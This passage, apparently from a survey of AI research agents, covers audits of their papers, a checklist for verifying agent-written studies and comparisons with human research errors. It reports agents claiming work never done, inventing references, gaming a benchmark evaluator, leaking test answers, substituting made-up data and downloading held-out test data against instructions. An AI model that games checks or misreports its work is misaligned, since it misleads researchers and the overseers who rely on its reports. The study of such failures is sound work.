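The developers compared it with four other systems on five computer-systems problems. Every system used Gemini 3.1 Pro and wrote 15 papers. The score check covered only four of the problems because scores on the fifth depend on the hardware.

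| System | Scores confirmed by a rerun | Papers whose method matched the code | References that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 0 of 159 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 196 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 42 of 201 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 | 21 of 222 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 337 |

ScientistOne did best overall, but its lead over the best rival on each measure is small. DeepScientist had one fewer confirmed score and AI-Researcher two fewer matching papers, differences that could easily be chance. The systems also differ in many ways besides the evidence links, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the links or the verifier. The same team designed ScientistOne and the audit around one standard, which favours ScientistOne. The AI Scientist v2 scored low on code matching partly because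 it was hard to adapt to these problems.

The system also traced 627 of 639 numerical claims (98%) to the log lines it had cited. This check accepts differences of up to 5%, so a reported accuracy of 84% would match a logged 80%. It compares only the values, not what they measure, so it might also accept a baseline's score credited to the new method.

Evidence links don't reveal a metric shortcut either, because the score is a real output. One ScientistOne solution raised its score by rearranging table columns in a way the benchmark's evaluator didn't detect. The audit recorded no violation because only one of five AI judges flagged the solution, although the developers disclose the case.

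### Remedies without a control

The largest trial of record-keeping had no comparison group. In the experiment Maier summarises, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server and chat rooms for twelve weeks. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Other agents used the saved output files to recompute the main findings and reproduced every claim they tested. This suggests the ledger of 1.92 million numbers was accurate where they checked it, but it doesn't show that the agents would have reported more wrong numbers without the ledger.

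Before publishing, 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory issued a total of 32 public corrections to their own claims. Nobody knows how many errors they left uncorrected. Negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, and agents cited them just as often. Only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Equal credit may have reduced the temptation to exaggerate, but the experiment had no comparison group that was rewarded only for positive results.

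One self-correction followed a specific warning. An agent editing a journal within the experiment read the code of three submissions and found a serious fault in each, including a script that overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submitted paper, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the paper's experiment, and withdrew the paper. Accuracy was 91.7% with the leak and 64.6% without it. The agent could find the fault but hadn't done so before submitting the paper.

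The journal's referees did worse when they saw only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

Some conclusions were wrong even though the numbers were accurate. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. In one case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a service refuses further requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Tracing the plot through a ledger would not reveal this mistake, because the data came from real output files.

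Other remedies are still mainly proposals. The system in *AutoResearch* (2026) requires independent verification before it accepts a claim and treats a well-supported negative result as a valid outcome. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* proposes a harness that links each claim to the plan, code and experiment behind it. In its case studies, the records were more often sufficient to verify claims, but identifying which component caused a gain still required separate tests.

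Lossfunk recommends evaluating results from raw data and logs rather than from a model's interpretation, and saving checkpoints so that an agent can recover from a failure without simplifying the method. It also had Claude Code record its decisions and files at the end of each session to reduce lost context, but didn't measure whether this worked.

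## Checking a finished agent-run study

A reviewer or colleague who receives a finished study can't change the harness that produced it, and may have only an afternoon to decide whether to believe it. The checks below start with quick ones that could overturn the main claim. This order is a recommendation based on the audits described earlier and has not been tested as a protocol.

| Step | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
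|---|---|---|
| 1. Obtain the code, result files and full logs | Analyses with no code or output behind them | Everything inside the files |
| 2. Trace the headline number to its run | Invented, misattributed and contradicted numbers | Hard-coded values saved under the right name; bugs |
| 3. Compare the method text with the code | Substituted methods, unused components, typed-in scores | Subtle bugs in code that broadly fits the description |
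| 4. Inspect the data split and the evaluator | Leakage, undisclosed subsets, metric shortcuts | Pretraining contamination; columns that only an expert would recognise as leaks |
| 5. Count the runs and seeds | Best-of-many selection, single seeds, untuned baselines | Runs that the log never recorded |
| 6. Rerun the cheapest decisive experiment | Scores the code can't produce; gains that vanish with new seeds or a fair baseline | Any fault that the rerun repeats |

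The request for files should include failed runs and any plan written before the results. If a file is missing, the claims that depend on it stay unverified.

Tracing the headline number and reading the code come next because those checks failed most often in *Into the Unknown*. The quickest way to read an unfamiliar repository is to find the line that wrote the number and work backwards to the scoring function, the model and the data. This skips code that had no effect on the result. If the number belongs to the baseline, the reader can stop.

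Repeating the headline run is seldom the best use of a rerun, since it also repeats any leak or silent bug. A better choice is the cheapest run that could make the claimed gain disappear, such as the baseline with proper tuning or both methods on a clean split. (Tests for particular bugs appear in the section on writing the code.)

Agents can do much of the rerunning. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language-model workflow on 4,452 published replication packages. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, more than three quarters of the total, so someone still has to decide which discrepancies matter.

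### What the paper alone can't show

Luo and colleagues measured how much the extra files help. Earlier sections gave their AI reviewer's results for single faults. The table combines all four (unsuitable benchmarks, leakage, metric misuse and selective reporting):

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty projects caught | 47.0% | 78.3% |
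| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

When the reviewer had only the paper, it flagged faulty and sound projects at almost the same rate, so its warnings were nearly uninformative. Adding the logs and code made the warnings useful but not reliable. If the reviewer's mistakes on the four faults were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm on about 77% of completely sound studies. The experiment added the logs and code together, so it can't show which helped more.

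AI reviewers at a real conference did no better with agents' papers. Chen and colleagues took 38 Agents4Science papers in which FabScore had found fabricated claims, and used a language model to check whether the reviewers had raised concerns about those claims. The reviewers had flagged 142 of the 1,027 claims, or 13.8%. They flagged about half of the 27 claims based on the wrong data and a third of the 117 misreported results, but only 10.2% of the 883 claims where the experiment differed from its description.

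Those 883 mismatches are hard to see without opening the code. Of the 49 reviews that noticed a problem, about 31 spotted a contradiction within the paper, and only two mentioned a mismatch between paper and code. The comparison is a little unfair to the reviewers, because their job was to judge the papers as a whole. Tang and colleagues note that current automated reviewers aren't designed to detect fabricated results, so they added an audit of the source files to their human reviews of FARS.

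If the files are unavailable, a reader can still screen the tables for signs of fabrication. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) uses a language model to look for mismatches between a table's wording and its numbers. It identified most fabricated tables in its test collection with few false alarms, but it is meant for choosing which papers to examine by hand and can't establish where a number came from.

### A program that traces numbers

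Tracing one headline number by hand is quick, but a paper may contain hundreds of numbers. The program that Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote to trace them works in three stages:

1. It looks for the reported value in machine-written result files, allowing for rounding and for percentages stored as fractions.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the words attached to each matching entry, such as its name and file path.
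3. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are nearby wrong values. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593 in steps of two in the last digit, leaving out the true value.

The program certifies a number if its best context score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score. The score is

score = shared words / (√(distinct words in the two contexts together) × √(words in the paper's context))

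Suppose a paper reports a test accuracy of 91.4% for a "drift filter" in a sentence with six meaningful words. One result file contains the value 0.914 under a name and path with five words, three of which ("drift", "filter" and "accuracy") also occur in the sentence. The two contexts contain eight distinct words, so the score is 3 / (√8 × √6), or 0.43, which is well above the threshold. But if the entry is called `val_accuracy`, the number is a validation score and the paper wrongly reports it as test accuracy.

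The decoys may prevent that mistake. If the folder holds many similar runs, one of them may well have a validation accuracy of 91.2%. That decoy then scores as high as the real number, so the program leaves the number for a person to check. Without such a decoy, the program would certify the wrong number.

Such errors were uncommon in practice. The program certified 85 of 211 hand-labelled results, and the annotators had judged 78 of those 85 (92%) traceable. The context score accounted for most of the separation between traceable and misattributed numbers. The decoys cut the share of deliberately wrong values that passed by coincidence from 18.9% to 1.3%.

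The main drawback is that the program certified only 23% of the results, after correcting for the way the sample was drawn. Of the 126 it didn't certify, 80 were traceable. Some of these were in sentences with several numbers, which weakened the match, and others came from large grids of similar results. Failure to certify a number is therefore not evidence of an error. The program can also certify a number that comes from a flawed experiment.

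Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence the annotators had seen. It recognised nearly all the traceable numbers, but it accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, while the program accepted seven. On results not used to tune either method, the two agreed on 52 numbers, 51 of which were traceable. A sensible approach is to run the program first, use the language model to sort the numbers the program can't certify, and check by hand any number the conclusion depends on.

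### Agents that answer questions about a run

A full log can run to millions of lines. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every action in an organised record, and audit agents that search it. A scientist can ask an audit agent which analysis supports a claim, or have it reproduce a result.

To test the auditors, the researchers took 50 claims from a run and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They scored the auditors by F1, which combines the share of flagged claims that were wrong with the share of wrong claims that were flagged. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor probably missed most of the altered claims when it had only the report.

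Auditors did worse on the records of two other systems, where the evidence was harder to find. In one case, a report dropped a warning that the agent had used the same validation set to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission because the evidence was scattered over several experiments. A complete log is therefore less useful if its related parts aren't linked.

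The researchers then gave eight human reviewers one hour to find planted errors in an agent-written paper on predicting the effects of protein mutations. Four reviewers had only the paper and code, while the other four also had the run's record and an audit agent.

| | Paper and code | With record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
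| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The gap is large, but each group had only four people. The second group had both more evidence and an assistant, and some planted errors may have contradicted only the logs, which the first group never saw. The findings that matched no planted error could be false alarms or real faults in the paper. In one session, the audit agent reported a numerical error, then withdrew the claim when a reviewer challenged it by pointing to a figure.

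*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams in Assessing Research* (2026) found no such advantage over people working alone in a related task, assessing reproducibility in quantitative social science. Published studies in that field don't come with a step-by-step record for an assistant to search, which may account for some of the difference.

The audit agent's most convincing success was discovering that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded held-out test data despite an instruction not to, an error that nobody had planted. It also identified the round when this happened. The researchers restored the state from before that round, blocked the source of the data and continued.

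### Planted errors and natural ones

Automated checkers now find nearly all planted errors in at least one setting. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduces the CRED benchmark, which measures recall, the share of planted errors a checker finds, on economics papers that evaluate public policies. On papers with a single error, the first reasoning models had a recall of about 30% in early 2025. The best models reached about 83% by February 2026, and Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% in July. The lowest cost of reaching 50% recall also fell by a factor of about 90 within a year.

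Despite the 99% figure, a paper may contain errors when the checker finds none. Recall falls when a paper contains several errors, and the checkers' stated confidence is too unreliable for deciding when a person can skip the review. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured false alarms with an older model, so the number Codex 5.6 Sol raises is unknown.

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Someone who alters a number in a finished report usually leaves the true value in the log, so a careful comparison exposes the change. But when an agent misunderstands its task, the same misunderstanding can run through the plan, code, log and paper, so comparing them reveals no contradiction. Test designers are also limited to the kinds of error they have thought of, and they tend to choose clear cases so that they can grade the answers.

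In a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent made an error that is harder to catch because recognising it requires some knowledge of biology. The agent needed to identify paralogs, which are genes descended from a common ancestor gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes starting with "CD" as related. A later audit found the mistake.

Natural papers also seldom have just one error. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report in *The Economist* about an AI checker that examined 1,000 agent-written papers from Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's project. The checker found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842. The same report describes an experiment on economic theory by Alexis Akira Toda, who found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but doesn't reliably replace human judgment in finding it.

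Errors reported by an AI checker also need to be verified. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examines a widely shared claim that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. An astrophysicist looked at a few of them in papers he knew and judged that some weren't errors. In one case, the AI's objection to a comparison with observations relied heavily on a calibration that the field generally avoids. Durrett doesn't estimate how many of the 872 are false. Still, a reader should have an AI checker cite the file and line behind each objection, especially since two judge models gave different verdicts on many of the same *Into the Unknown* papers.

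### The six steps on an invented study

Suppose an agent-written paper reports that a drift filter raises pump-failure prediction accuracy from 88.1% to 91.4%, averaged over five seeds. The data cover 40 pumps, and one training run takes three minutes.

1. **Files.** The agent's repository contains the code, the results and a log of every run. One robustness table has no code behind it, so the reader marks it as unverified and moves on.
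2. **Headline number.** The value 91.4% occurs only as the validation accuracy of run 12. The same run's test accuracy is 90.2%, while the baseline's 88.1% is a test score. The gain shrinks from 3.3 points to 2.1.
3. **Method.** The paper describes a small network that learns how each sensor drifts. The code only adds a column with the average of the last 24 readings. Any remaining gain belongs to that average.
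4. **Split and evaluator.** The same function scores both methods, but the code shuffled the rows before splitting them, so readings from every pump are on both sides. The new column may help the model recognise the pumps that fail often.
5. **Runs and seeds.** The log lists 18 runs of the new method with different settings, all with seed 42, and one baseline run with default settings. The five seeds don't exist, and the baseline had no tuning.
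6. **Rerun.** Tuning the baseline over 18 settings would take 54 minutes. Comparing both methods on pumps absent from the training data, with five seeds, takes 30 minutes and could also overturn the claim, so the reader does that first.

Each seed draws a new set of test pumps, which both methods share:

| Seed | Baseline | With the added column | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.1% | 82.7% | +0.6 |
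| 2 | 86.0% | 85.6% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 84.7% | 85.0% | +0.3 |
| 4 | 83.2% | 82.7% | −0.5 |
| 5 | 86.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |

The average difference is 0.1 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.7, so a two-point gain on new pumps is very unlikely. The reader can skip tuning the baseline, because tuning could only make the new method look worse.

The reader would still miss an error in the supplied data. If every failure in the factory's maintenance records were dated a day late, the code, logs and rerun would still be consistent. Finding the error would require someone who knows how the factory records failures.

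## How the errors compare with those of human researchers

Human researchers also leak test data, neglect their baselines and publish numbers that their code doesn't produce. Agents' error rates are hard to interpret without a human rate for comparison, and nobody has yet measured both in the same way.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would give people and agents the same research questions, with similar time, money and instructions. Auditors who didn't know who wrote each paper would then apply the same checklist to all of them, with access to all the code and logs. The papers should also be at the same stage, because published human papers have usually been revised and peer reviewed, while most audits of agents use the paper as the agent submitted it.

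If 30% of people's papers and 50% of agents' papers had a serious fault, such a test would need about 90 papers from each group to detect the difference with 80% power.

Existing studies offer little basis for comparing agents' errors with those of human researchers. Lee and colleagues audited only agents' papers, as did Chen and colleagues. *ScientistOne* describes its standard of evidence as the same for human and machine authors but applies it only to autonomous systems. Tang and colleagues write that faults such as untraceable numbers distinguish AI-generated papers from human ones, but their reviewers examined no human papers.

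Two studies meet part of the standard. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) gives agents questions that published papers have already answered and grades their conclusions against the human ones. Because the grader treats the human conclusion as correct, an agent would lose marks for avoiding a mistake in the original paper. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired 390 AI-generated papers with human-written papers on the same research problems and applied the same measures to both. The AI paper scored worse in 85.9% of pairs, but the measures covered how well the parts of each paper connect, such as how many tables the other sections never mention, and not whether the experiments were right. Leading venues had accepted all the human papers, while most of the AI papers had passed no comparable selection, so some of the gap may come from selection rather than from who wrote the papers.

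### Agents on two unpublished questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues) reports the closest test, which it calls a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's own authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the problem.

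The two questions came from submissions to the 2026 NeurIPS conference. One was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled through its weights. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model for tabular data, such as TabPFN, becomes less accurate because the incoming data have changed. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the OpenClaw harness, had six days for each question, $3,000 for model calls, further credit for GPUs, and open internet access.

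| Criterion | Personality traits | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents managed all the engineering, including hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments. From their logs, the researchers identified five ways in which the research itself failed:

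- The agents misjudged what a publishable paper requires. They dropped ideas after tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, then presented underpowered negative results as findings.
- They responded uncreatively to flaws in the design. When AI reviewers objected, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of building a better experiment.
- They didn't backtrack from dead ends. The tabular-data agent had rejected six approaches within 14 hours, and tried no new one in the remaining days.
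- They managed their resources badly, and both left more than half of the money for model calls unspent.
- They drifted from their instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, for example.

A rerun of the tabular-data question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in the Codex harness, had most of the same problems. It differed in its spending, using up its $3,000 in just over two days.

Some of the reviewers' objections concern errors that human researchers also make. The tabular-data agent wrote its own version of a rival method, D3M, although the original code was public. The other agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting words typical of it, which the reviewer called potentially circular. Misreporting was rarer. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five before the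 final draft.

The evaluation covered two questions and five runs, including pilots, which is too few to give an error rate. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own solutions. Nobody audited the human papers alongside the agents' papers, and the human teams used far more time and computing power. The results are good evidence that these agents did weak research, but they don't show that agents make more experimental errors than people.

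### The human record

Evidence on human errors comes from separate studies that each looked for one kind of fault.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who also worked on the shadow evaluation, reported in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) that leakage had affected 294 papers in 17 fields. Later counts reached the 648 papers in 30 fields mentioned earlier. These counts include only known cases, so they don't show what share of all papers are affected. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected leaks in studies that predict civil wars, complex models no longer clearly outperformed logistic regression, a much older and simpler method.

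Researchers often report statistics that are inconsistent with each other. A program called statcheck recomputes p-values from the test statistics printed beside them. It would flag a psychology paper that reported t(28) = 2.20 with p = 0.01, for example, because the correct p-value is about 0.036. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study that used statcheck to examine about 250,000 p-values. Around half of the papers contained at least one p-value that didn't match its test statistic. Most of these errors were small, but in about one paper in eight, the correction could change whether a result was significant. A related check, GRIM, detects impossible averages. If 20 people give whole-number ratings, their mean must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported mean of 3.47 must be wrong.

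Human researchers have long used weak baselines too. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural recommendation methods from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simpler methods, once tuned, often beat six of those. More recently, Claude Opus 5 built baselines that matched or beat 12 of 36 deep-learning methods from leading journals, as described earlier.

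Human researchers also run too few seeds. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' averages differed so much that they looked like results from different algorithms. The paper notes that published results often averaged fewer than five runs, and that some researchers were already reporting only their best few.

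Attempts to reproduce whole papers give a broader but less precise measure. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites one study in which the results of only 26% of 204 papers in *Science* could be reproduced, and another in which a researcher tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers from their text and succeeded with 63.5%. Many of the *Science* authors never supplied their data and code, so the failures don't show that 74% of the results were wrong.

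Failures by agents are even weaker evidence against the original papers. In tests by Salunkhe and colleagues, failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so the agents often gave up early. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit in which runs failed for 85 of 133 results, but the agent judged that only 17 of those failures required the authors to act. The agent also found problems for the authors to fix in three results that ran successfully, which brought the total to 20, or 15% of all results.

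### Recent automated checks

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to search 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas or text that contradicts a table. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. In 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers, it flagged at least one that might affect the results or their interpretation.

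Human experts confirmed 263 of 316 flagged mistakes in a sample of papers, and the checker caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes. If those rates held across all the papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 real mistakes. More than half of the flagged mistakes were mathematical. Others resemble agents' errors. For example, one paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million.

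The checker read only the papers, so it could not find most of the faults that audits of agents look for. Such checks are especially likely to miss what a paper leaves out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Together, the AI reviewers caught 93, and all seven they missed were deletions of information.

Studies that also examine files are closer to the audits of agents. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) used a tool that writes scripts to regenerate the tables in software-engineering papers. With its help, the researchers found 20 inconsistencies between papers and their files. These were in 13 papers, or 57% of those studied, all of which had a badge certifying that their files were reusable. In nine cases, the public code or data differed from what the authors had used for the paper. Four cases were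 rounding errors. The researchers reported the 16 that were not rounding errors, and the authors confirmed 14.

Similar mismatches occur in other fields. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) reports that 22.4% of individual method descriptions in bioinformatics papers were inconsistent with the code. This figure leaves out five papers whose code links no longer worked. *ReproBridge* (2026) records 238 contradictions between machine-learning papers and their code. For example, one paper gives a learning rate of 0.0001, but its code uses 0.001. An AI-assisted search produced this list, and no person has validated it as an error rate.

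Recent papers are also not a purely human sample. R&D World reports that an analysis of more than a million papers and preprints found signs of language-model input in up to 22% of computer-science papers. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, lists 100 invented citations in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. AI writing may therefore explain part of the rise that Bianchi and colleagues found at NeurIPS, from 3.8 flagged mistakes per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Older papers give a cleaner baseline, and they show that people made plenty of mistakes without AI help. The checker flagged 4.1 mistakes per paper at ICLR 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released.

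### Which errors seem commoner in agents or in people

The table gives the most plausible reading of these separate records. Only a study of both groups could confirm it.

| Error | Probably commoner in | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage, weak baselines, too few seeds | Neither, on present evidence | No comparable rates |
| Choosing the best run or analysis | Neither, on present evidence | Depends heavily on incentives and instructions |
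| Paper that contradicts its code or files | Agents, for serious cases | Rates overlap, and people release fewer files |
| Claim of work never done | Agents | Human evidence comes mainly from surveys |
| Stand-in data presented as real | Agents | Nobody has counted the human cases |
| Number from the wrong run | Possibly agents | Human run files are seldom available |
| Invented reference | Agents | Many recent human cases may involve AI |
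| Unpublished negative result | People | Agents' behaviour varies with the set-up |

The gap looks largest for claims of work that never took place. The judge in *Into the Unknown* found such claims in half of the agents' papers. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) combined surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data or results at least once. Some scientists presumably didn't admit it, but the question covered their whole careers rather than one paper. The agents' figure also includes fairly minor false claims. Even allowing generously for these differences, it's hard to believe that half of human-written papers describe work that was never done.

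Human researchers are probably also more likely than agents to notice when placeholder data were never replaced. A person may build a pipeline on random data and forget to swap in the real data, but someone who spent months collecting the real data is likely to notice. An agent whose download fails can substitute made-up data and produce a finished table in minutes, without anyone looking at the data.

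Invented references show the clearest numerical difference between AI agents and human researchers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes an audit in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 probable fakes among 97.1 million references, or about one in 24,000. In the *ScientistOne* audit, the five systems' rates ranged from zero to about one in five. Zhang and colleagues found at least one faulty reference in 8% of Codex's papers, 36% of Claude Code's and 72% of Kimi Code's, though they also counted real works with incorrect details. The rate in biomedicine rose twelvefold from 2023 through 2025, which suggests that language models also produced many of the recent fakes in human papers.

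It is still unknown whether agents mix up runs more often than people do. Checking this requires the output of every run, which authors rarely publish. Agents can produce many similar result files in a few hours and may have forgotten which is which by the time they write the paper, so they have more opportunities for this error. But people often copy numbers into tables by hand, while an agent can easily generate the table from the files.

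Human researchers seem more likely than agents to leave negative results unpublished. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports, which journals accept before the results are known. In the experiment with 936 agents described earlier, 22.6% of studies supported their main hypothesis. But that experiment gave negative results equal credit, and agents in other tests searched hard for a positive finding. The lower share among registered reports suggests that rewards shape what people report too.

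### Repetition, career risk and records

A thousand agent runs may come from a single model, which makes its errors harder to average out. Suppose that errors shift each study's result with a standard deviation of σ, and that the errors in any two studies have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average of n studies is then

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If each study's error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 50 independent studies is uncertain by about 0.3 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the uncertainty rises to 1.1 points, and adding another 50 studies barely reduces it. Agent Laboratory's tendency to pick the first four benchmarks on a list is an error that would repeat across studies. People also share bad habits, such as relying on the same weak baseline, but they differ in training and experience, so their errors are probably less correlated.

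When agents repeat an error, one correction to the harness can also remove it from every later run. Checking with a different model also helps. In Litvak's test, the best single reviewer caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, but the reviewers together caught 93, because some caught errors that others missed.

Training may make agents' errors harder for people to notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to human judges. If those judges share a blind spot, the agent can learn to make errors they miss, and later human reviewers will tend to miss them too. The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how often this happens in agents' experiments.

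An agent also has no career to lose. A researcher who invents a result risks embarrassment, dismissal and losing colleagues' trust, which probably discourages the most blatant false claims. But researchers also have a reason to exaggerate, because they need publications to get jobs and grants, which an agent doesn't need. Formal penalties are rare. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* puts retractions at no more than a few per thousand papers, and R&D World reports that journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of the biomedical papers with invented references, none of them because of the references. Someone who publishes an agent's paper under their own name still takes a risk, but may not know which parts to worry about.

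Agents leave fuller records than human researchers, which makes them look worse in a comparison. Human teams may keep code histories and laboratory notebooks, but few record every abandoned run or the reason for each change. As described earlier, Luo and colleagues' automated reviewer caught many more faulty projects when it had the logs and code. Suppose it reviewed 100 faulty human papers without logs or code and 100 faulty agent papers with both. At the measured rates, it would catch 47 of the human papers and 78 of the agents'.

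### Old faults at scale, or a different kind of error

On one view, agents mostly make the same errors as humans, but faster. They learn from human papers and code, and pick up the field's habits, such as using single seeds and untuned baselines. Human papers also often contradict their own files. The 57% rate found in software engineering is higher than the rate for Claude Code in the audit by Zhang and colleagues, although the two studies counted different things. If this view is right, known remedies such as held-out test sets and registered plans should work for agents too, and the main new problem is the volume of papers.

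On the other view, agents' errors are different in kind. A person who can write a working simulation, analyse its output and produce a polished paper has normally run the simulation, and readers rely on this, often without noticing. An agent can produce an equally polished paper even if the simulation crashed, so good writing and technical detail are much weaker evidence that the work was done. Remedies for human research, such as peer review, don't fully address this, because reviewers usually assume that the experiment happened.

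Both views are partly right. There is strong evidence that AI agents and human researchers make the same kinds of mistakes when designing experiments, that is, in choosing the data split, baselines, metric and number of runs. But the evidence is also strong that agents differ in how they report their work, making false claims about what they did and inventing references far more often than the human record would suggest.

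That difference may not last. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6-Astra made one false claim of completed work in 15 papers, while several other agents made such claims in most of theirs. If later agents report their work as accurately as GPT-6-Astra, the errors that remain will look more like those of people, and readers will need to check the experiment's design more closely than whether the report is accurate.
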